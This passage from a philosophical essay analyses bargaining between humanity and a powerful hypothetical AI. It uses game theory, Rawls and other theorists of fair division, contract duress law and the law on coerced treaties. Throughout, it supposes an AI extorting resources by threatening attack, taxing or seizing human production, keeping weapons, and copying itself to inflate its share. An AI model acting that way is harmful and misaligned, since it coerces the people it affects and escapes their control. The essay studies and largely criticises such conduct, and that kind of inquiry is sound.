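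If such an AI has no rivals to whom the humans could flee, it can either seize everything now or take a regular tax that leaves them a reason to keep producing. Let *S* be what it gains from seizing everything, *T* what it gains from the tax in each period, and *s* the smaller amount it can take in each period after a seizure. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. It prefers to tax when

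δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

that is, when the discounted loss of future takings is at least as large as the extra gain today. With made-up values of 100 for *S*, 60 for *T* and 20 for *s*, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, taxing forever is worth 600 to it and seizing everything is worth only 280. At 0.3, seizure wins by about 109 to 86.

A patient AI of this kind would be worse off if it ruined the humans, so a demand backed by ruin would be a threat on the strategic test, whereas for an impatient AI ruin would be the best choice. Neither would leave the humans in peace, because a dominant AI gains more by taxing than by trading and so takes a share whether or not anyone agrees. The tax involves no threat on the strategic test, but it is theft on a rights-based baseline, and Thompson also calls it a kind of theft.

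The humans in Thompson's model do somewhat better when rival AIs compete for them, because an AI that takes too much drives them away. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything may pay them in advance, because they produce only enough to live on until it pays, and it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson describes the humans as threatening to withhold production, but this is not a threat by the strategic test. Any surplus they produced would be stolen, so they do best to hold back even if this influences nobody.

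Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only if the humans can't impose credible penalties, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient. This is reassuring only as long as *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning the AI needs living, willing humans to produce what it wants. If machines could work the mines better than people, *s* would exceed *T*, no amount of patience would satisfy the inequality, and the AI would be in the profitable-attack case.

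He also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans own but harms them as a side effect, as a polluting factory does. The humans might pay it to stop, but it was never trying to influence them, so the strategic test doesn't count this as a threat. A theory based only on what people dislike would count far more as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Michael Gorr accepts that demanding a fee to give up a habit one's neighbour strongly dislikes would be coercive. Smith's offer to watch less television if Jones pays him would then be coercion. To distinguish Smith's television watching from pollution that kills people, one has to say what Smith and the AI have a right to do.

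The table applies the tests to four proposals the AI might make. In the plain trade, the AI proposes an equal split of the joint plan and will otherwise live apart. In the refusal to help, it demands 85 units for deflecting the asteroid. In the two attack cases, it demands a larger share and will otherwise attack.

| Proposal | Expected baseline | Moral baseline | Subtraction baseline | Power to enforce | Strategic test |
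|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trade | Offer | Offer | Offer | Not coercive | No threat |
| Refusal to help | Offer, unless the AI normally helps | Threat if the AI has a duty to rescue | Offer, unless the humans depend on the AI and the price is unfair | Not coercive, unless the AI created the danger or cut off other help | No threat, unless an unpaid rescue would benefit the AI |
| Costly attack | Threat | Threat | Threat | Coercive | Threat |
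| Profitable attack | Offer, if the humans should expect an attack | Threat | Threat, if one subtracts the attack as well as the proposal | Coercive | No threat, unless the AI made the attack profitable in order to press the humans |

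## Should the power to harm count in a fair division?

One could condemn the AI's demand as a threat and still think that a just division of the 100 units must reflect the AI's power to make it, because no other division would last. Philosophers have argued about this since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite devoted his inaugural lecture at Cambridge to a quarrel between two musicians.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

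Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagines two neighbours, Luke and Matthew. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. According to a review in The Spectator (1955), both men have only the same one hour free each day. Braithwaite asks how they should share out the evenings.

Each man most prefers to play alone, and would rather listen to the other than have both play at once. Luke also prefers silence to hearing both instruments together, but Matthew does not. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned these preferences into payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) reproduces. Multiplying the payoffs by 18 gives whole numbers.

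| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 18 | 4 |
| Matthew plays alone | 9 | 18 |
| Neither plays | 3 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 2 |

If the two men can't agree, both play, which neither wants. When Luke is playing, Matthew would rather keep quiet (4) than join in (2), and when Matthew is playing, Luke would rather keep quiet (9) than join in (0). But each man strengthens his bargaining position by declaring that he will play regardless, just as the humans and the AI each gained by threatening to strike.

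Braithwaite divides the evenings so that both men gain equally compared with the din. He compares their gains using a common unit drawn from the structure of the game. He assumes that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his safest strategy to the one that most restricts his neighbour, as long as the neighbour plays safe. On these numbers, one unit of Matthew's is worth 1.2 of Luke's. The neighbours have no obvious reason to accept this as the right exchange rate, but it does give a definite answer.

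Out of every 43 evenings, Matthew plays on 26 and Luke on 17. Luke's total is 17 × 18 + 26 × 9 = 540, so he gains 540 over 43 evenings of din, which would have given him nothing. Matthew's total is 17 × 4 + 26 × 18 = 536, a gain of 450 over the 86 he would have got from the din. In the common unit, Matthew's gain is also worth 540.

Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke only because the fallback is the din. If a breakdown led to silence instead, and both men enjoyed playing as much as before, the same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Luke would then gain 492 over the fallback and Matthew 410, which is also worth 492 in the common unit.

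Nash's solution favours Matthew even more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, it gives him 13 evenings out of every 14 if the din is the disagreement point. A defender of either rule can say that it treats the men alike, because Luke would have had the advantage if he had minded the din less than Matthew did.

### Rawls's drummer

Rawls (1958) answered Braithwaite in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* by changing the instruments in the example. Luke now plays violin sonatas, and Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time. Matthew has nothing to gain from giving up an evening, so by Braithwaite's method he may fairly play whenever he likes. Rawls concludes, "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness".

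The trumpeter would lose by carrying out his threat, like the AI in the costly-attack case. The drummer in the new example would play anyway, so he makes no threat by the strategic test and is closer to the AI in the profitable-attack case. Rawls's objection therefore covers any power to impose harm, whether or not its holder would lose by using it.

One could accept the result because an arbitrator who can't stop the drummer has no better advice to give. Rawls grants that game theory may describe how amoral egoists behave, and objects only to using it to explain what fairness is. In his view, no method can explain fairness if it starts from a particular dispute and takes the parties' preferences and relative positions as given.

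His alternative is to settle the principles before the dispute. He imagines self-interested people who want to complain about the rules of their society but must first agree on the principles for judging complaints. Those principles will bind them in future circumstances that they can't foresee. Someone who proposed that the louder neighbour should get more evenings might later live next to someone louder than himself. Each person will therefore choose principles as if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

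This version of the argument has a gap, because people know their present circumstances and are uncertain only about the future. A party that expects to stay the strongest has little reason to reject a principle that rewards strength. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls closed the gap by placing the parties behind a veil of ignorance, where they know neither their own abilities nor their position in society. The drummer could not favour himself there, because he would not know that he was the drummer. Rawls writes in the same book that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

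The veil removes Matthew's threat advantage, but it doesn't by itself produce an equal timetable. John Harsanyi also thought that people should choose principles without knowing who they would be, but he had them maximise their average expected payoff. Each evening that passes from Luke to Matthew lowers Luke's payoff by 9 and raises Matthew's by 14, which is 16.8 in Braithwaite's common unit. On Harsanyi's approach, someone with an equal chance of being either man would therefore give Matthew every evening. Luke might find this just as unfair as Braithwaite's proposal, but it wouldn't result from Matthew's power to make noise.

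Rawls compares any inequality with an equal division. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes the later works in which Rawls states this benchmark. In those works, Rawls rejects using people's existing holdings, which may already reflect luck and past injustice, as the baseline for measuring their gains. He argues that a fair agreement must exclude the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

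None of this gives a selfish reason to step behind the veil to a party that already knows it is strong. Rawls acknowledges that his procedure represents the constraints of having a morality. In 1958 he also assumed that the parties were roughly equal in power, so that none could normally dominate the rest. He applied his theory to societies that met this condition, which humanity and an AI that could devastate it would not meet.

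### Why power might count

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so everybody has reason to make peace. His successors ask what kind of peace people would agree to if they were less evenly matched.

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan begins with people who have no agreed property rights. They divide their efforts between producing goods, taking other people's and guarding their own, until no one can gain by dividing their effort differently. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. Suppose one islander ends up with 60 sacks of grain and a weaker neighbour with 30, and together they could produce another 30 if they stopped raiding and guarding. If they share that gain equally, they have 75 and 45.

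A philosopher might propose 60 sacks each instead. The stronger islander would gain nothing by agreeing, and even a slight improvement in his weapons would tempt him to start raiding again. Buchanan concludes that a distribution of rights is secure only if nobody expects to do much better by reopening the conflict.

Ken Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) adds that no one outside society can enforce its basic agreement. The agreement must therefore be an equilibrium, in which each party does best by complying as long as the others do. Binmore believes fairness helps people choose among the many such agreements. But he expects the standards they use to compare their gains to adapt to the balance of power over time, until the division they consider fair is the one they would have reached by Nash bargaining.

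This view has a practical advantage over Rawls's because it doesn't require the powerful to care about justice. Its defenders can reasonably argue that a principle is of little use to the weak if the strong ignore it. They can also argue that the weak may be much better off accepting an unequal peace than fighting a war for equal terms.

Buchanan admits that if one side is strong enough, the agreement might resemble a contract of slavery, under which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive. Both sides would still be better off than they were under the violence that came before. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that law and morality forbid people to sell themselves into slavery even when both parties would benefit. That prohibition is hard to explain if justice consists only of mutually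 beneficial terms.

### Gauthier's proviso

David Gauthier wanted to base morality on rational self-interest, as Hobbes had, without letting the strong profit from violence. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he proposed restricting what people may bring into a bargain. His proviso, adapted from John Locke and Robert Nozick, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's. Like Frankfurt, Gauthier judges whether someone is worse off by how that person would have fared in the other's absence. Bargaining starts only after each side has given up whatever it gained by breaking the proviso.

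In the running example this again puts the humans' baseline at 40, and the AI can't use the attack to lower it. Gauthier has his own rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, but for two parties with transferable value it gives the same result as Nash's. The humans and the AI each get 50, whether an attack would leave the AI worse or better off.

Gauthier thinks even self-interested people have reason to accept the proviso, and he argues against Buchanan with a fable about masters and slaves. The masters find coercion expensive, so they offer to remove the chains if the slaves will keep serving voluntarily. Both sides would be better off. But only the chains had made the slaves serve, so they have no reason to continue once the chains are gone. An agreement based on coercion may therefore collapse when the coercion stops.

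The fable works only if the masters give up their means of coercion. An AI that kept its weapon after the agreement could go on collecting 85 units a year for as long as the humans believed it would attack. The humans might resent the arrangement, but they would have the same reason to hand over the units each year as they had at the start.

Gauthier's second argument is about which dispositions benefit the people who have them. He recommends what he calls constrained maximisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators even when defecting would bring a greater gain. In Gauthier's view, a rational person will cooperate only on fair terms, because people who are known to keep unfair bargains encourage others to impose them.

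If the humans had this disposition, an AI in the costly-attack case that had not yet committed itself to anything would do best to respect the proviso and take 50. In the profitable-attack case it could get 60 by attacking, so the humans' refusal to accept unfair terms would not persuade it to settle for 50. Gauthier's argument therefore works only when the AI would not gain from aggression alone, but the humans most need protection when it would. Gauthier acknowledges that when the parties are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker, and that his theory gives the stronger party no reason to stop.

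The proviso also depends on prior claims to resources, as the musicians show. If either man lived alone in the building, he would play every evening and get 18 each time. No timetable can give both men what they would have had without each other. The drummer could even say that he is only doing what he would have done if Luke had never moved in. To settle their dispute, we would need to know who has a right to quiet.

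This problem is hard to see in the running example because each side already has its own part of the resources when they live apart. Suppose the humans could have produced 80 units from all the resources if the AI had never existed. If they count as the owners of everything because they came first, the baseline is 80 for them and nothing for the AI, and the split is 90/10. The AI could reply that nobody owns distant galaxies merely by evolving first. We can't use the proviso to decide between these positions until we know which resources belonged to whom.

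### Those who cannot threaten

The political philosopher Brian Barry opens *Theories of Justice* with the musicians and uses them to contrast two ideas of justice. In justice as mutual advantage, the right terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given their bargaining power. In justice as impartiality, they are those that everyone could reasonably accept without using a bargaining advantage. Barry defends the second idea, which assumes that people are willing to act on reasons others can accept even when they could get more by force.

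One of the main objections to basing morality on mutual advantage is that it leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer and no power to do harm. A severely disabled person may contribute less than others would have to give up for him, and cannot punish them for leaving him out. Gauthier accepts that such people, like animals, fall outside this kind of morality.

Defenders of mutual advantage can reply that the strong often love someone weak, as parents love their children, and will insist on terms that protect them. Healthy people also have reason to support insurance, since anyone may become disabled. But the weak are then protected only if powerful people care about them or fear ending up in their position. An AI with no human relatives and no prospect of becoming human would have neither reason to protect us.

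People who don't exist yet are in the weakest position. Suppose that 5 of the humans' 50 units would go to people now alive, and 45 to people born later. A deal that gave 10 units to the living, nothing to later generations and 90 to the AI would benefit every negotiator. If the living cared only about themselves, they would accept it, and under a theory based on the negotiators' mutual advantage, the deal would not be unjust. This is a serious defect in a theory for dividing the long-term future, because most of the people affected would have no part in the negotiations.

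The objection also protects AIs. Imagine an early AI that has interests but can't defend itself. The humans can switch it off and produce 80 units alone. If power sets the baseline, the humans may demand 90 units and leave the AI with 10. Humans who approved of this and then complained when a stronger AI demanded 85 would be changing their principle to suit their position. Rawls requires people to commit themselves in advance to prevent this.

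### What each baseline gives

The table applies the baselines to both attack cases. Each entry shows what the humans and the AI have at the baseline, followed by the split of the 100 units.

| Baseline | Costly-attack case | Profitable-attack case |
|---|---|---|
| Power, if the AI can commit to attacking | (−40, 30), split 15/85 | (−40, 60), split 0/100 |
| Power, if the AI does whatever suits it best without a deal | (40, 40), split 50/50 | (−40, 60), split 0/100 |
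| Non-interaction, each side holding its own resources | (40, 40), split 50/50 | (40, 40), split 50/50 |
| Non-interaction, the humans owning everything at first | (80, 0), split 90/10 | (80, 0), split 90/10 |
| Equal entitlement | (50, 50), split 50/50 | (50, 50), split 50/50 |

The two power baselines differ in the costly-attack case because Buchanan's natural distribution depends on what the parties would actually do without an agreement. Without one, an AI that had not committed to its threat would live in peace, if we ignore what each side might spend on weapons and defences. A follower of Buchanan could therefore reject the 15/85 split without appealing to any moral principle. The AI could claim 85 only under a theory that also counts committed threats.

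In the profitable-attack case, the humans get nothing under either power baseline and 50 units if power doesn't count. An equal division gives them the same 50 units as a baseline of peaceful separation only because the two sides would do equally well apart.

### The AI's own claim to a share

Suppose the AI is more productive, and living apart would give the humans 20 units and the AI 60. Nash's formula then gives the humans 30 of the 100 units and the AI 70. The AI gets more than half without threatening anybody. Those who think people deserve the fruits of their contribution will think the AI has a real claim to the larger share, regardless of its ability to attack.

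An egalitarian can dispute even this claim. The AI didn't earn its abilities, and it may owe them to human engineers and centuries of human writing. Rawls would start from an equal division and allow the AI more only if the inequality also benefited the humans. He could approve of giving the AI 65 units if that led it to raise the total from 100 to 120, because the humans would then get 55 instead of 50.

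G. A. Cohen objected to similar arguments for paying talented people more. He compared them to a kidnapper's argument that parents should pay because they will otherwise lose their child. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper himself has made payment necessary. Rawls's argument holds if the AI needs the extra 15 units to produce more. But if it could do the same work for 50 and refuses to, it is using its power to withhold work to get more than an equal share, and the benefit to humans doesn't make its refusal fair.

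The AI might also have a claim because it has interests, meaning that its existence can go well or badly for it. It would then be wrong to treat its share only as a loss to the humans. An equal-entitlement baseline would have to include the AI, but the size of its share would depend on how the parties are counted. Rawls allows nations, firms and churches to count as persons in questions of justice, although he gives human individuals a certain priority. If humanity and the AI count as two parties, each gets 50 units. If every individual counts separately, a single AI is one among billions and its share is close to zero.

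Counting individuals creates another problem if the AI can copy itself. Once its copies outnumbered humans by three to one, they would be entitled to 75 of the 100 units. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds might reproduce very quickly and get more well-being than humans from the same resources. We could refuse to count copies that an AI made only to increase its share, just as the strategic test ignores preferences that an agent adopted to extort. But the copies would not have chosen to exist, and if they had interests, it would be hard to justify punishing them for their creator's strategy.

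An AI might instead pursue goals without having any interests. The payoffs in Nash's theory describe only how an agent chooses, so they don't show whether anything is good or bad for it. If the AI has no interests, raising its share from 50 to 85 helps it achieve its goals but makes no one better off, unless achieving those goals benefits somebody else. Fairness to the AI would then give no reason to leave it anything, although the humans might still have to share their portion fairly with each other and with people not yet born.

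Not everyone would accept that conclusion. Some philosophers hold that having a desire frustrated is bad for the one who has it, even if they don't feel frustrated. By that standard, an AI with sufficiently desire-like goals might have interests. Others base fairness on the ability to propose terms and keep them, which an AI could have even if it felt nothing. If we are unsure which of these views is right, we have some reason to give the AI's claim some weight. The AI's ability to destroy what humans have is not evidence for its claim, because a being without interests could have the same ability.

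### What is fair and what will last

Rawls and the Hobbesians disagree largely because they are answering different questions. Buchanan and Binmore show which agreements powerful parties would have reason to keep, while Rawls and Barry ask which agreements people could justify to each other. They can therefore reach different answers even when they agree on the facts.

The difference is clearest if the AI has no interests. The humans could then take all 100 units without being unfair to it, but they still need its cooperation to produce them. In the costly-attack case, an AI that couldn't commit to attacking would leave if offered less than 40, so the humans can hope for at most 60. In the profitable-attack case, the AI could seize 60 units, so the humans can hope for at most 40. They would have good reason to give the AI the other 60 even though they owed it nothing.

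If the AI has an equal claim, a 50/50 split is fair and stable in the costly-attack case, because each side does better with it than by leaving. In the profitable-attack case, the same split is fair but unstable, because the AI could gain 10 units by attacking. Binmore would say, correctly, that the humans can't rely on that split, but it doesn't follow that a 40/60 split is fair.

Fairness can also help to make an agreement last. Rawls observes that people who accept their institutions as just feel no resentment, whereas in an unjust arrangement both sides may know that one of them is being forced. Humans living on 15 units would have strong reason to look for a way out, and the AI would have to use some of its resources to watch them. The formula leaves out those resources. Rawls's point applies less to the AI, which might keep or break an agreement without caring whether it was just.

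Equal divisions can arise without any sense of justice. Brian Skyrms simulated populations in which pairs of agents repeatedly played Nash's demand game, each claiming a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and more successful strategies became more common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 62 per cent of his 10,000 runs ended with everyone claiming half. But the agents all had the same fallback, so none had a threat advantage. The result explains why equals might settle on equal shares, but it gives little reason to expect equal shares between humans and an AI that can harm them without being harmed.

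Which divisions are stable can change while the fair division stays the same. In the profitable-attack case, if the AI had to use more than 10 units to overcome the humans' defences, attacking would be worth less to it than an equal split. Without such defences, the humans might reasonably accept 40 and let the AI have 60. They would be giving up 10 units to avoid an attack, and that reason would disappear if they later became harder to attack.

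## When is an unequal split a surrender to extortion, and does such a deal bind?

A split can be unequal without anybody having given in to a threat. The AI might get 70 of the 100 units because it contributes more, or 85 because it threatened to attack. The extorted part of a party's share is whatever it gets beyond what it would receive if neither side could harm the other and everything else stayed the same.

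| Case | Actual split (humans/AI) | Split without the power to harm | Extorted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI threatens the costly attack | 15/85 | 50/50 | 35, by the AI |
| The AI contributes more and nobody threatens | 30/70 | 30/70 | None |
| Equal contributors threaten each other | 50/50 | 50/50 | None |
| The AI contributes more and both sides threaten | 50/50 | 30/70 | 20, by the humans |
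| The humans own everything and the AI threatens | 50/50 | 90/10 | 40, by the AI |

An equal split can hide extortion. Suppose an AI would get 70 units and humans 30 because the AI contributes more. If each side can now threaten to reduce the other to −40, their fallbacks become equal, and the humans get 50 units instead of 30.

For the comparison, we must imagine both sides disarmed. Suppose humans and an AI contribute equally and threaten each other. If we imagine only the AI disarmed, the humans can take 85 units by threatening to strike. The AI would then seem to have gained 35 units through its weapon, although the weapon only prevented the humans from extorting those units.

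The extorted part of a share may still be fair. If the humans own all the resources, an AI that can't threaten them gets 10 units, which is too little if it has an equal claim. Suppose it instead obtains 50 by threatening an attack that would leave both sides with nothing. It has extorted 40 units but has no more than its due, like a worker who recovers unpaid wages by threatening to burn down the shop. If it demands 85, its claim covers 50 units and only the threat accounts for the other 35.

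### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test is harder to apply when the AI can use the same equipment to contribute and to threaten. Suppose it contributes giant lasers to the joint plan that propel the humans' spacecraft but could also burn their cities. If removing the lasers reduced the total to 80, each side would get 40, and 45 of the AI's 85 units would appear to be extorted. But ten of those 45 units come from the work the lasers do. It is better to leave the lasers in place and suppose everyone knows that the AI will never aim them at a city, which makes the extorted part 35 again.

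This solution fails if one side does the harm by withdrawing its contribution. Suppose the humans have come to depend on an AI that runs their farms and power stations, and their payoff would fall to −40 if it stopped. Stopping could be an attack or a strike, so a test that forbids it would deny an extortionist this threat but would also take away a worker's freedom to quit.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, discusses a similar pair of cases. A private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for a reasonable price of $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 bribe. Both customers pay because they won't get the medicine otherwise, but only the second had a right to it for free. We therefore need a moral baseline to decide which refusals count as harm before we can measure what anyone has extorted.

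The humans might also offer the AI 85 units out of fear before it has threatened anything. Garnett describes a violent husband who is too self-absorbed to notice that his wife arranges her life around his rages. She is subject to his will, although he isn't trying to control her. Removing the AI's power to harm would still show that fear accounts for 35 of its units, but the AI would have extorted them only if it had used a threat.

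Even "everything else fixed" can be ambiguous. If the AI used up 10 units building its weapon, then without the weapon it would have had 50 units alone and 55 under an agreement. The extorted part of its 85 units is 30 if we add those 10 units back when making the comparison, and 35 if we don't.

### Fair, reasonable to accept, and wrong to accept

Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint accepts unfair terms for a good reason. If the AI has committed itself to the damaging attack, the humans have the same kind of reason to accept 15 units, because they would otherwise get −40. Their acceptance doesn't make the split fair, just as handing over the wallet doesn't give the robber a right to it.

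It can be wrong to accept terms even when accepting them is prudent for oneself. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, imagines someone who murders innocent people because a threatener would otherwise break his phone. We expect people to resist such a threat. The humans would face a harder choice if the AI offered to spare them in return for helping it devastate another population. They would avoid a loss of 80 units by imposing a similar loss on people who had threatened nobody.

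The same objection applies to negotiators who give away the shares of people not yet born. The humans had to give something up because of the threat, but that doesn't justify making later generations bear the whole loss.

In American criminal law, a defendant who claims coercion must show that he had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the danger, but Wright notes that courts don't specify how far back they will look for one. The same problem arises for humans who knowingly built an AI that could devastate them, since they might have had a better choice years before the threat. That could make them partly to blame for their position, but it wouldn't give the AI a right to what it extorted.

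### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Garnett argues that "coercion" covers both a wrong that one person does to another and something bad in the life of the person coerced. The wrong generally involves a threat to violate someone's rights. It gives us strong reason to condemn the coercer, to excuse the victim at least partly, and not to hold the victim to a promise made under coercion. Coercion in the second sense is being subject to another person's will, which can happen without violating anyone's rights.

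A person is subject to another's will in this way if he acts because he believes this is his only means of avoiding something unbearable. The other person must have deliberately got him to act by helping to create that situation, or the false belief in it, and must have some purpose that doesn't motivate the person who acts. In Garnett's example, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000. If he has no right to the buyer's money, the buyer doesn't violate his rights by making the offer, but the man's only bearable choice is to do what the buyer wants. He would be just as coerced if the price were a million dollars, though that might remove the exploitation.

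Conversely, a threat can wrong someone without subjecting him to the will of the person who makes it. A corrupt customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays $100, and the traveller pays because a new one would cost $110. The official has wronged him, but the traveller could easily have refused.

The AI's demand for 85 units under threat of attack is coercive in both senses. If the AI has no duty to help, its demand for the same share for deflecting an asteroid is more like the kidney sale. Two equal sides that threaten to devastate each other may extort nothing on balance, yet each may sign because the other has made refusal unbearable. Each could then be subject to the other's will even though they divide the future equally.

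Coercion bears directly on whether a promise binds only when the coercion is a wrong. Being subject to another's will is still a reason to prefer a different arrangement, even when nobody has a right to cancel the existing one.

### Promises made from fear

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that fear alone does not release anyone from a promise. A prisoner who promises his enemy a ransom must pay it, and a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it. Even someone who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him. Hobbes reasons that the prisoner receives his life in exchange for the ransom, and that a person may bind himself to do anything he could lawfully do anyway. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, he adds that a promise made from fear is as voluntary as one made from greed.

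This conclusion depends on Hobbes's account of life without government, in which everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, so an enemy who threatens to kill you violates none of your rights. Anyone who thinks the humans have a right not to be attacked, even without a government, can reject the conclusion.

Hobbes wouldn't hold the humans to every term the AI might impose. He thinks a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because people make such agreements to protect themselves and can't be understood to give that protection up. A new reason for fear can also release someone from a promise, but a danger that already existed when they made it cannot. So the humans would have to keep the deal with an AI that only kept its old weapon, but perhaps not with one that started building another.

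The humans also differ from the ransomed prisoner because they receive their safety year by year, while he already has his life and freedom by the time he pays. Hobbes says that when both sides have yet to perform and no higher power can compel them, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement.

Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, agrees that force is much like other motives of hope and fear, but he thinks a promise extracted by force doesn't bind. A badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a suitable fee must pay it, while a man who promises money to a robber need not, although both made their promises to escape harm. Hume explains the difference by public interest, since he thinks people invented promises so that they could rely on one another. Enforcing promises to surgeons encourages them to treat the wounded, but enforcing promises to robbers encourages robbery.

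By this reasoning, the humans should pay an AI that deflects an asteroid but not one that calls off its own attack. The reasoning doesn't settle how much they should pay for the rescue. Hume's surgeon asks for a suitable fee, and 85 units for one unit of effort is probably not suitable.

Hume also doubts that staying in an arrangement proves consent. In *Of the Original Contract*, he describes a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. It would be absurd to say that the man freely accepts the captain's authority by staying. Likewise, if leaving the joint plan meant an attack, the humans could stay in it for centuries without consenting to its terms.

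### Duress in contract law

Courts in England and the United States generally let a person escape a contract made under duress. The person must usually show that the other party made an improper threat, that the threat led them to agree, and that they had no reasonable alternative. The contract is then normally voidable, so they can cancel it or keep it. If they keep performing it long after the pressure has ended, a court may decide that they have accepted it.

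The humans who agreed to 15 units would have a strong case that the deal does not bind them. The attack would violate their rights, they would have received 50 without the threat, and refusing would have left them with −40. While the AI kept its weapon, their continued payments would be little evidence of consent, because they would still be under threat. But if the AI disarmed and they kept paying for another century, the AI could argue that they had accepted the split.

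Wright doubts that the law has a reasonably definite idea of coercion. He asks how severe and how probable the threatened harm must be, and why a criminal defendant must face an immediate threat if a later one is just as certain. This uncertainty would affect the milder version of the AI's threat, a 10 per cent risk of attack, because judges could reasonably disagree about whether refusing was an acceptable alternative.

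### Treaties signed under force

States could once bind each other to treaties by force. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that if defeated states could escape their peace treaties, their enemies could be safe only by destroying them. A century earlier, Hugo Grotius thought that a ruler might not be able to keep the gains of an unjust war with a clear conscience, but he treated the treaty as valid.

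That changed after the Paris Peace Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a means of settling disputes. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise gains made in breach of the pact, and the League of Nations told its members to do the same. In 1938 the Munich Agreement required Czechoslovakia to give the Sudetenland to Germany. Rasmussen concludes from Munich that binding agreements let a strong state turn its military advantage into legal rights without fighting, and that concessions may fail to make the weaker state safer.

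Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. A void treaty has no legal force from the start, so the victim can't choose to keep it as it could keep a voidable contract. Rasmussen explains that this protects other states as well as the victim, because it reduces what an aggressor can gain by going to war.

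Nearly every peace treaty follows the use of force, so whether one is void depends heavily on what "procured" by force means. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that a rule voiding an aggressor's gains and upholding those of a state acting in self-defence is too simple, because one must still ask whether unlawful force procured the treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone*, a 2026 commentary on a possible peace between Russia and Ukraine, distinguishes two readings of the word. On the broad reading, a treaty is void if coercion significantly influenced its conclusion. On the strict reading, it is void only if force left the victim unable to resist the pressure to sign.

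A 10 per cent risk of attack would probably void the humans' agreement on the broad reading but not on the strict one, since they could still refuse. The certain attack is harder to classify, because the humans could physically refuse to sign but have little freedom when the choice is between 15 and −40.

EJIL: Talk! favours the strict reading and accepts that a valid treaty may include concessions to an aggressor if the victim helps to determine the terms and can still refuse. It also warns against arguing that a treaty must have been coerced because no free state would have agreed to its terms. Similarly, a 15/85 split does not by itself prove extortion. We also need separate evidence of what the humans would have received without the threat.

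Past treaties provide little guidance. Rasmussen finds that peace treaties since 1945 overwhelmingly conform to Article 52. According to EJIL: Talk!, few peace treaties have followed unlawful force since the convention, some of those included concessions by the victim, and nobody used Article 52 to invalidate them. The rule may have deterred aggressors, or victims may have had no safe opportunity to invoke it, but there are too few cases to tell which.

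### What a victim loses by being free to cancel

Suppose the humans promise the AI 85 units, it gives up its weapon, and they then keep their promise with probability *r*. If they break it, the split returns to 50/50. The AI therefore expects 50 + 35*r* units, which is 35*r* more than it would get without the threat. If committing itself to the costly attack uses up 7 units, the threat is worth making only when *r* is above 20 per cent. A rule that lets victims repudiate coerced deals lowers *r* and may prevent the threat.

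In the profitable-attack case, the same rule can be disastrous. The AI can get 60 units by attacking, and the humans promise it 70 not to attack. The promise is worth 50 + 20*r* to the AI, where *r* is the probability it assigns to the humans keeping their word, so it prefers the deal only if *r* is above 50 per cent. If it thinks *r* is only 30 per cent, it expects 56 units from the deal and attacks. The humans end up with −40, whereas a binding promise would have left them with 30.

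This is a numerical version of Burlamaqui's argument. If the humans handed over the resources before the AI disarmed, they would instead have to trust the AI's promise to disarm. The stream of payments that Schwarz and Sonin favour would give the AI a reason to keep its weapon in case the payments stopped.

The rule is useful because it discourages threats before anyone makes them. Once the AI has built its weapon and committed itself, the humans may wish they could make a binding promise, but if they could, the AI would have had more reason to build the weapon in the first place. Rasmussen describes the same conflict in international law, between making peace now and upholding rules that preserve peace later, and argues for upholding the rules.

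That answer is more persuasive in a world of many states than in a single bargain over the whole future. When Ukraine refuses to recognise a conquest, other countries benefit if later aggressors take notice. If humanity faces a single AI and no later threatener, the rule can help only by influencing that AI before it commits itself.

### A division that machines enforce for ages

Contract law and Article 52 both assume that someone can later refuse to perform. But automatic systems might allocate the resources exactly as the original parties specified, and their successors could not intervene. The humans' promise would then be certain to take effect, whether or not it was morally binding. In the profitable-attack case, this would let the humans gain safety in exchange for their promise, but in the costly-attack case it would guarantee the AI its extra 35 units for as long as the systems ran.

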